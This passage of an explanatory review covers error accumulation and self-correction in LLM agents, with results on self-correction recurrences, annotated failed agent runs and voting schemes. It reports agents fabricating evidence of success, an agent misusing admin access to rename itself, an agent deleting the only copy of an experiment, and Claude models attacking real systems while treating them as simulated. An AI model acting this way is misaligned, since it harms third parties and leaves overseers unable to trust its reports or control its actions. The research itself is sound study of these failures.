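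The paper gives each response a distortion between 0 and 1, based partly on missing or wrong facts and partly on the distance between embeddings, and adds up the distortions over the run. The proof uses a forecast of the final total, which after each call equals the expected total given everything that has happened so far. The forecast already includes any predictable change, so on average the next response leaves it unchanged. This property makes the forecast a martingale.

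If no single response can move the forecast by more than c, a standard result called Azuma's inequality limits how far the final total can stray. With 95 percent probability, it exceeds its expected value by less than about

2.4 · c · √T

so four times as many calls allow only twice the deviation. Fan and colleagues show that

c = 1 + α/(1 − βB)

where α is the strength of a response's influence on later ones, β is the factor by which that influence shrinks at each step, and B is the number of later queries that a response can affect directly.

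The theorem's result follows largely from its assumptions. Since no response can have a distortion above 1, the total over T calls can't exceed T, however serious the errors are. Total distortion can also grow linearly while the success rate falls exponentially, as in the pⁿ model. The theorem also assumes that βB is below 1, which makes the influence of every response fade. It therefore can't show that agents damp their errors, only what happens if they do.

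Fan and colleagues tested the theory on three models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using tools that returned fixed, stored answers. Distortion rose by about 0.5 per call in runs of up to 60 calls, which is consistent with linear growth. In the main tests, which used ten calls, total distortion could not exceed 10. The theorem's limit is too high to rule out any result in these tests, since it would be about 13 for Qwen2-7B even if the responses had no influence on one another. The researchers compared the runs with a tighter limit of 9.15, calibrated to their data, and the measured average was 5.26.

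The researchers also chose the strength of the dependence between queries, setting β = 0.7 in the main tests. Because they chose this value, their estimate of 0.68 to 0.71 from the results is weak evidence that influence would fade at this rate in an ordinary agent run.

The paper's advice to check against an authoritative source about every nine steps also comes from β = 0.7. An influence that shrinks to 70 percent of its size at each step falls below 5 percent after ln(0.05)/ln(0.7), or 8.4 steps, rounded up to nine. This is a reasonable estimate of how long an error matters, but a strange way to schedule checks, because an agent would check its sources less often when its errors lasted longer. At β = 0.9, the formula gives 29 steps.

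## Can models find and repair their own mistakes?

Regular checks help only if the agent can recognise a mistake and fix it. Researchers call a model's attempt to do this self-correction. Sometimes the model gets new information, such as a test result or a web page. In intrinsic self-correction, it only rereads what it has written. In the Lisbon run, the agent could find the mistake by opening the conference website, but probably not by rereading its itinerary.

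### Noticing, locating and repairing

Self-correction combines three abilities. In the Lisbon run, the agent has to notice that something is wrong with the trip, locate the cause in step 1, and fix it by finding the right date and rebooking. Li (2026) tested these abilities separately in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. Three older models attempted 500 school maths problems, and Li then gave each model its own wrong solutions. In one test, the model judged whether the solution was correct. In two others, it tried to correct the solution, either without help or with a hint about where the error was, taken from the model's own attempt to locate it.

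| Model | Wrong solutions | Noticed | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it detected, presumably because it solved the problem from scratch when asked to check it. GPT-3.5 detected most of its errors but repaired only about a quarter. The detection scores are hard to interpret because the test contained only wrong solutions, so a model that labeled every solution wrong would have scored 100 percent.

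The hints roughly halved the repair rate for two of the three models, perhaps because they pointed to the wrong place. Li concludes that the hints hurt all three, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired eight errors with them and five without. Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that models could correct reasoning errors when told where they were, but were bad at locating them themselves.

Some errors are also harder to repair than others. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses the type of error and then prompts GPT-4 for a matching repair. It fixed 78 percent of arithmetic errors but only 54 percent of false premises, the category that includes the misread conference date. GPT-4 also wrote the test problems, so the exact figures mean little, but it is plausible that false premises are harder to repair.

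A model that is told which of its answers are wrong doesn't have to find its own mistakes. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), telling five models this raised their accuracy above ordinary self-reflection by between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o). The questions had four options, so a model that ruled out its old answer and guessed among the rest would be right a third of the time. Models clearly have trouble repairing mistakes as well as noticing them.

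### A recurrence for accuracy

Suppose a model reviews all its answers once per round. Let c be the chance that a right answer survives the review and f the chance that a wrong answer gets fixed. If A is the share of answers that are right before the round, the share afterwards is

A′ = cA + f(1 − A)

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that the model repairs. Accuracy stops changing when A′ = A, which happens at

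A* = f / (1 − c + f)

Each round multiplies the distance from A* by c − f. The share of wrong answers follows the earlier recurrence for errors, with a multiplier of c − f and a new-error term of 1 − c. The table shows what happens to a model that starts at 80 percent.

| Round | c = 0.95, f = 0.10 | c = 0.99, f = 0.50 | c = 1, f = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 78% | 89% | 82% |
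| 5 | 73% | 98% | 88% |
| 10 | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Limit | 67% | 98% | 100% |

With c = 0.95 and f = 0.10, the model repairs 10 percent of its wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of its right ones. Accuracy still falls because the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. In the first round, accuracy drops 4 percentage points from spoiled answers and gains 2 from repaired ones.

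This process is stable in the sense that the effect of the starting accuracy dies out, so accuracy would settle at 67 percent even if every first answer had been right. Newton's method also converged smoothly after the number under the root changed from 2 to 3, but on the wrong root.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates how high the repair rate f must be, relative to the damage rate 1 − c, for a round of review to improve accuracy. At 75 percent accuracy, f must be more than 3 times the damage rate, and at 95 percent, more than 19 times. A model that is right 95 percent of the time therefore can't gain from a review if it spoils more than about 5.3 percent of its right answers, even if it repairs every wrong one.

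### Do real models follow the recurrence?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the recurrence and tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They estimated c and f from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones. Llama 3-8B approached the same accuracy whether it started with all right or all wrong answers. When they prompted it with "Are you sure?", its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell towards a lower limit.

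*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports counts that can be used to compare c and f across models. In the study, 29 open-weight models revised their answers once without new information. The last column below applies the recurrence to these counts, assuming c and f would stay the same in further rounds. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about short texts.

| Model and test | c | f | Accuracy before | After one round | Predicted limit |
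|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 35.0% | 17.4% | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 48.1% | 79.5% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 97.5% | 27.3% | 92.5% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 98.6% | 20.7% | 85.8% | 87.6% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 94.6% | 35.0% | 89.3% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one gained 26 points, while the larger one lost a point because it started above its limit. The smaller model's first score is far below its usual GSM8K score, so the first prompt may have given it too little room to work through the problems. If so, its gain might come more from a second try than from skill at finding errors.

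Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 comparisons on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. All five revision prompts that Zhang compared lowered average accuracy on BoolQ, and the prompts that pushed hardest for a change lowered it the most.

The best-known negative result also came from a model with a high starting accuracy. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 GSM8K problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich points out that GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, depending on how many of the nine wrong answers it repaired, which can't be determined from the totals. When Huang and colleagues let it revise only the wrong answers, it repaired four, bringing the total to 195.

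Newer evidence is more favourable. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), self-correction improved the pooled results on every benchmark. Gemini Pro gained less than weaker models on two hard tests, which is consistent with it having fewer errors to repair. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns. Changing nearly every answer makes c very low unless the replacements are also right.

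It is less certain whether c and f stay constant over many rounds. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant for Llama 3-8B, but in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* the gains fell almost to zero after the first revision. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, followed six small or older models over five rounds. On open-ended questions, early changes often repaired mistakes, while later ones increasingly made right answers wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the models rarely changed their answers. Rahmani and colleagues kept all earlier answers in the record, whereas Yang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer, which may explain some of the difference.

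A mixture of easy and hard errors would also make f fall. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of repairing half of its errors in each round and no chance of repairing the other half. Its overall repair rate is 25 percent in the first round, 17 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. Even if it never changed a right answer to a wrong one, its accuracy would rise from 80 percent to a limit of 90 percent. A prediction that assumed the first round's repair rate would continue would put the limit at 100 percent.

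### Errors in the model's own text

A model may fail to repair a mistake even when it knows how. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error in two places. In one version the user's message contained the wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the wrong answer stood at the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

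1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy drops when the error it must correct is its own rather than the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after the user's error and 20 percent of the time after its own, its blind spot is 75 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had little or none.

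Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. With thinking mode off, the added word raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 4.5 to 79.3 percent. In thinking mode, its accuracy was 89.4 percent. The model could evidently fix these errors but didn't start checking for them.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Ordinary training examples rarely contain words that signal a change of mind, such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. After Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, the model's blind spot shrank by 76 percent.

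The blind spot was measured with planted errors, so it isn't the rate at which models miss their own errors in normal use. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They may not have known the right answer for most of the rest. The comparison also changes more than the apparent author, because a model has to reply to a user's message but can stop after its own complete answer. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these effects.

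### Do reasoning models recover?

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models, which learn to follow requests but not to write out long reasoning. They tested 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to look for failures in the reasoning. The recovery rate is the share of answers that were right even though the reasoning contained at least one failure.

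| Test | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

The reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as the instruction-tuned models on three tests, about equally often on two, and less than half as often on the logic questions in LogiQA2. But the measure counts some answers that involved no recovery. The list of failures includes skipping necessary steps and reaching the right answer through wrong reasoning, which GPT-4o labelled a lucky guess. A lucky guess always counts as a recovery because it is a listed failure that ends in a right answer. On LogiQA2, the instruction-tuned models took shortcuts in 34 percent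 of answers and the reasoning models in 20 percent, and the shortcuts often worked. This may partly explain why the reasoning models recovered less often on that test.

Comparing repeated attempts at the same problems gives better evidence. Qwen3-4B tried 250 mathematics problems eight times each. Attempts in which the model corrected itself were more accurate than other attempts at the same problem, by 27 percentage points for the reasoning version and 8 for the instruction-tuned one. The reasoning version's corrections thus seem to have been more useful, although an attempt that was already going well might also be more likely to contain a successful correction.

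Reasoning models often try other solutions after finding one. *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"; Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first solution with the later ones for five models on the 2025 AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. By its counts, later solutions fixed a wrong first solution only 1 to 8 percent of the time. On both tests, every model spoiled more right first solutions than it repaired wrong ones, so the net effect on accuracy must have been negative. The researchers left out cases in which both solutions were right, so the share of right first solutions that were spoiled can't be calculated.

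The "forest" is the set of trees the researchers made by using language models to link each error to the earlier one that had most likely caused it. When they corrected an error lower in a tree, the original error kept producing new ones, but correcting the original error slowed their growth, even after it had spread.

In another test they told Qwen3-8B that an early step was wrong, so it didn't have to find the error itself. While it was still writing its first solution, it made a real correction 67 percent of the time. In later solutions it made a fake correction 64 percent of the time, changing the wording but keeping the old logic, and refused to correct anything another 31 percent of the time. Timing may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Nyandwi and colleagues. Reasoning models can repair an error in the middle of a solution, but they seem much worse at it once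 they have a complete answer. The drafts that misled models in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were also complete solutions.

### Rewriting and bug-fixing that settle down

When a model revises a text repeatedly, it often stops making changes. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 improve the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times in a row. At temperature zero, the first round changed about 6 percent of the text and the last about 0.03 percent. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. Gemini preferred the final version to the original in all ten cases it judged and found that the meaning was preserved.

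The abstracts contained no planted mistakes, so this experiment shows only that the wording converges. A model would presumably also stop changing an abstract with a wrong number in it, since the prompt told it to preserve all numerical values.

Programs allow a better test of correctness because they can be run. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two small models to find and fix bugs in each program. The models saw only the current code, without test results or earlier versions. Some programs were correct to begin with.

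When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fixed one supposed bug at a time in programs that started out correct, it broke a correct version in 29 percent of rounds and repaired a broken one in 6 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 42 and 4 percent. Rewriting the whole file did less damage, but models still reported bugs in correct programs.

If repair and damage rates were constant, Gemini's figures imply that about 17 percent of the programs would be correct in the long run. Its rates for programs that started out broken imply about 8 percent. Constant rates would lead to the same percentage regardless of how many programs started out correct, so the rates can't be constant for all programs.

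At temperature zero, a model given the same code always makes the same change, so a program that returns to an earlier version will repeat the same cycle forever. Some programs settled on one version, correct or not. Others cycled, with the model repeatedly adding and removing the same change. A few of these cycles alternated between a correct program and a broken one, so whether the final program was correct depended only on when the repair process stopped.

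The researchers also found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B's internal state that was linked to its representation of the code as buggy. Pushing the state away from that direction stopped the edits, so all correct programs stayed correct and all broken ones stayed broken (c = 1 and f = 0 in the recurrence). Making a model less likely to flag bugs protects its right answers but doesn't make it better at telling them from wrong ones.

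### What new information adds

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, found no earlier work in which prompting alone produced reliable self-correction on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, when an answer could be split into parts that were easy to check, or after large-scale training. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, a method called SCoRe. In later results, low starting accuracy also helped.

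Reliable feedback raises c as well as f. If a program passes a complete set of tests, the agent has no reason to change it, so it keeps the right answer. With a perfect check, even a repair rate of 10 percent slowly raises accuracy, as in the last column of the earlier table. Yang and colleagues simulated a perfect check by stopping revisions as soon as an answer was right, and accuracy rose well above the limit for unaided self-correction.

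Feedback from a weaker model can be worse than none. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by a Mistral model for each of 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent. When Mistral received solutions from Llama, the stronger model, its accuracy rose from 35 to 85 percent.

Agents that use websites and software get feedback from almost every step, because a click in the wrong place changes the screen. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs by agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. The agents made 1,403 errors and recovered from 725 (52 percent) without help, often within a few steps. In one run, an agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the problem at the next step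 and soon returned to the airline's page.

In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the researchers found no point at which the agent recognised the error. An agent might, for example, keep switching between two product pages for no reason and then choose the right product. So agents can repair some errors by carrying on with the task, much as Claude 3 Haiku did by solving maths problems again.

The recovery rate was 55 percent for tasks on a simulated desktop and 33 percent for tasks on live websites. The models and agent software differed between the two sets, and the website records lacked screenshots, so they may not show every recovery.

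### The newest models

The strongest models of late 2026 still sometimes give up a right answer when they have no independent way to check it. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, to choose the fastest of four designs for computer systems that run language models. Each model had the help of a simulator with a deliberate flaw. In one problem of each pair, the flaw changed the predicted speeds but the simulator still recommended the best design, while in the other it recommended the wrong one. A model that always trusted the simulator would therefore get exactly half of the answers right.

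After its first choice, each model was asked to review that choice and name any flaw that mattered. It received no new evidence but could open files it had skipped. The review helped the strongest models return to sound recommendations they had wrongly rejected, but several other models made new errors. Models could also identify the flaw correctly and still choose the wrong design, so noticing a problem was again not enough to correct the decision.

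Hwang and colleagues found that asking for a review often changed how much a model trusted the simulator more than it improved the model's judgement. After the review, GPT-6 Sol was right on 95 percent of the problems where the simulator's recommendation was sound but only 37 percent of those where it wasn't. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 77 and 57 percent. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, but GPT-6 Sol trusted the simulator too much, while Grok 4.7 was more willing to overrule it whether or not the recommendation was sound. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol ended with high accuracy on both kinds of problem.

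## Where do errors begin in failed agent runs, and are they caught?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers planted the mistake or could calculate the right value at every step, so they knew where the error began. In an ordinary run, someone has to read the record to find out. Several groups did this in 2026 for large collections of runs and found that errors often begin early and persist even when something in the record contradicts them.

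### An account with a new name

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. It was using the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user management page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and waited.

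For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Two tool results contained evidence of the mistake, but the agent neither flagged a problem nor tried to fix one.

The belief that Alex had received the question was equally wrong throughout the run, but it stayed in the record, and every later turn relied on it.

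### Ninety-five failed runs

That run comes from a separate collection. The main study covers 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of attempts at questions that require web searches and other tools. A separate copy of Anthropic's model Claude annotated each run, reading it in full and filling in 38 fields, such as where the error began and whether anything contradicted it. Claude had to cite a specific place in the record for each step it named, but the researchers have no figures for how well its answers agree with those of people following the same instructions.

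Claude marked the origin of each failure, meaning the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the end of the run. In the Who&When runs, the median origin was 18 percent of the way through. The final wrong answer, or the end of a run without an answer, typically came 5.5 steps later. In 42 percent of origins, the agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. Another 26 percent were fabrications, such as reporting the result of a search the agent never made.

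In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already there when the agent made the mistake. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 60 runs (88 percent of the 68), an agent received it and changed nothing. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

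An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a problem in 29 runs (31 percent). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but relied on the same false belief, so the agents repeated the same loop in a different form.

### A command that printed nothing

Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a larger study of coding agents, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). It examined 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of these, 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then reviewed each failed run and settled the labels. Their agreement on the main labels ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

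In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything. The agent continued as if the command had worked and wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. No error message appeared until step 23, when its attempt to add the pages failed because it wasn't in a repository.

The annotators marked three points in each failed run:

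- the decisive error, which determined the failure
- the point after which the agent made no successful recovery
- the first visible sign of trouble

The median failed run had 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the point of no recovery at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16.

In 57.9 percent of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common specific error was an unchecked assumption, at 30.7 percent. Missing knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8 percent.

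Only 18 percent of failed runs stopped soon after the point of no recovery. In 24 percent, the agent mainly spent the rest of the run fixing the wrong problem, typically for another 21 steps. Agents claimed success with made-up evidence in 26 percent of failed runs, and 84 percent of these fabrications began at or after the point of no recovery.

### Ignored or lost?

An agent can fail to use information because the agent overlooks it or because its record no longer contains it. Wang, Bai and colleagues separate these cases in the April 2026 study where they added subtasks to existing tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks, and used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories.

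In one example, a shopping agent starts by filtering for new items. After a long search, it puts a renewed item in the cart, although the requirement for a new one is still in its context. The researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They use a separate category, memory limitation, for cases where the software has cut or summarised earlier text and the agent can no longer read it. An agent that made better use of the text in its context could prevent catastrophic forgetting but not memory limitation.

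Planning errors and the two memory problems became the dominant failures as tasks grew longer. Two people who each labelled the same 40 failed runs agreed with a kappa of 0.61, while the model and one person agreed with a kappa of 0.84 on 40 runs. The model could therefore reproduce one person's judgements, but a second person might have disagreed with both.

### What failed runs leave out

A collection of failed runs leaves out the runs in which an agent repaired an early error and succeeded. Suppose agents make an early mistake in 1,000 runs, and each run's record contains evidence that contradicts it. In 900 runs, the agents use that evidence to repair the mistake and succeed. The other 100 runs fail, and in 88 of them the agents ignore the evidence. A researcher who saw only the failures would report that agents ignored the evidence 88 percent of the time, but the rate across all 1,000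 runs is 8.8 percent.

The finding that no response removed the error has a similar problem, because Claude marked mistakes whose consequences had reached the final failure. A mistake that agents had fully repaired was unlikely to qualify. Qi and colleagues found that agents do repair other errors in failed runs.

Probability also partly explains why decisive errors come early, since they would tend to do so even if every step were equally risky. If each step of a 27-step run had a 3.9 percent chance of a decisive error, about 66 percent of runs would fail, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' sample, and the median decisive error in the failed runs would come at about step 10. The measured median of 7 is only somewhat earlier. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain the difference, and so could agents' tendency to continue long after the decisive error, which makes failed runs longer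 than the tasks require.

Some agents also go wrong late. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,758 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified. When the capable models failed on two common agent frameworks, the agent had already reached the right code in 60 to 69 percent of those runs.

### Adding the successful runs

Zhao and colleagues also found that 71 percent of their successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Visible signs of an error appeared about equally often in successful runs (74 percent) and failed ones (72 percent). But agents responded to at least one such sign in 92 percent of successful runs and only 37 percent of failed ones.

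This comparison is the best evidence in these studies that using the available signs matters, but the counting method exaggerates the gap. Responses counted at any point in successful runs, but in failed runs they counted only before the point of no recovery, which typically came before the first visible sign.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 successful and failed runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5 percent of runs, and in 38.5 percent they never detected the mistake. Zhao and colleagues' figures imply a similar success rate after an error, about 27 percent, if 71 percent of their 610 successful runs and all 1,184 failed runs contained one. Both studies rely heavily on the Terminal-Bench benchmark, so the similar rates are not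 independent confirmation.

Software-engineering agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered because the environment gave them detailed feedback, while computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but remained stuck.

Successful runs can also cause damage that the score doesn't show. In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, even though the folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

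### Which error counts as the first?

The studies don't all measure the same thing when they report where an error began.

| Study | Runs | Error marked | Who settled the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | 95 failed | Earliest mistake whose consequences reached the failure | Claude |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 failed, 610 successful | Error that determined the failure, chosen in hindsight | People, after a draft by Claude |
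| Rahman and colleagues | 2,518 of both kinds | Earliest wrong step, judged on what the agent knew at the time | People |

In the Lisbon run, all three definitions would probably pick out the misread date. If the agent had first misread the hotel budget and then corrected it, Rahman and colleagues' annotators might mark the budget error, while the other two definitions would still pick out the date.

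The choice of definition affects which step counts as the origin. Who&When's annotators marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The step Claude identified as the origin matched theirs in 40 of 88 runs, came earlier in 37 and later in 11. When it came earlier, the wrong assumption was usually already in a plan or list of facts, and the step the annotators marked acted on it. When it came later, the annotators had mostly marked a real error that the agents later repaired.

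Language models are also unreliable at finding the first mistake in a run. Rahman and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, against their human labels. At best, a model identified the first mistake in 26.8 percent of software-engineering runs and 32.3 percent of computer-use runs. Claude's labels in the study of 95 runs may be more accurate, since 59 percent were within one step of the human label, but people still need to check them.

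Human annotators can miss the cause too. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by one system, a content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators blamed one of the other agents in 21 of those 25.

None of these collections covers the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may make better use of contrary evidence, but a review of incidents involving several 2026 models found that the problem persists.

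### A false belief that survived the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Some models kept treating the real internet as part of the simulation.

Anthropic tested whether one of them, Claude Mythos 5, could have recognised the evidence. It showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run on its own, and they judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1 percent as real. A second model identified 31 percent of the evidence as real while investigating the question, compared with 66 percent for a separate copy. The models could often interpret the evidence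 correctly, but they interpreted it differently after a long run based on the opposite belief. Tsui found a similar blind spot for errors in a model's own text.

The models' own recent activity also made new instructions less effective. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of the task's limits, the model stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays if the reminder came just before its next action. If the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40 percent.

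Mistaken beliefs only partly explain the incidents. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It later concluded that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they had been reckless. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not clearly change its actions. Only an unambiguous statement that they were real reliably stopped it from pursuing its original plan. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack.

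### Errors that persist without growing

In the recorded runs, as in some of the laboratory experiments, many errors last because nothing removes them. The agent waiting for Alex and the one building a website in the wrong folder kept their false beliefs unchanged from step to step, as the model in Serval's ledger test did with a wrong count. Such a belief has a = 1 in the recurrence for errors, whereas each step in the upward calculation of the integral multiplied the error.

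The annotations of the 95 failed runs fit this description. Agents kept and reused false information in 74 runs, but Claude found one error influencing several later events in only 23. In 34 runs, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure, which is closer to accumulation than amplification.

The damage can grow even when the agent's mistaken belief stays the same. An agent with the wrong folder or date in mind can keep adding pages that have to be moved or bookings that have to be cancelled. The quadratic bound for imitation learning describes the same kind of growth.

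Rahman and colleagues found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong, which points towards amplification. Self-conditioning could produce this pattern, but so could hard tasks or a single false belief that leads to several wrong actions in a row. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change the record while keeping the task the same, as in the ALFWorld test with inserted failures.

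Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested a simple program that reads only the words of one turn at a time. On one benchmark, it located 65.7 percent of planted errors but only 20 percent of natural ones. GPT-4.1, which could read each turn along with all earlier ones, located 48.1 percent of the planted errors and 54.5 percent of the natural ones. The natural failures came mostly from a different kind of task, which may explain part of the difference.

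Repair matters even when errors don't grow. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance of failing for good. If agents never repair errors, about 10 percent of runs have avoided failure after 100 steps. If agents have a 25 percent chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60 percent of runs have avoided failure by then.

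## Which ways of running an agent damp errors?

An agent's method includes both its model and the procedure around the model: what the agent can read, how many answers the software samples, when it checks a result and what it does after a failure. A developer can change the procedure while keeping the same model and task, much as one can run the integral's formula upwards or downwards.

In the recurrence for errors, a procedure can lower d by stopping new errors before they enter the run, or lower a by removing errors already there. Voting on every step lowers d, while rollback and corrections that the agent acts on lower a.

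### A million steps without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Under the pⁿ formula, a model that gets 99.9 percent of its moves right has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting the first 10,000 moves right.

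*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed the whole puzzle without a mistake. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. MAKER makes fresh calls to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, but nothing else from the run. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt.

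MAKER samples several replies to each prompt and accepts one when it leads every other by k votes. Suppose there are only two candidates and each vote goes to the right one with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that puts the right candidate k ahead, and swap every vote. The new sequence puts the wrong candidate k ahead, and it is (p/(1 − p))^k times less likely. The chance of accepting the wrong candidate is therefore

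1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

The table shows the results for p = 0.9.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Average votes per move | Chance of a million correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 730 | 3.7 | 0% |
| 6 | 1 in 531,000 | 7.5 | 15% |
| 7 | 1 in 4.8 million | 8.7 | 81% |
| 8 | 1 in 43 million | 10 | 98% |

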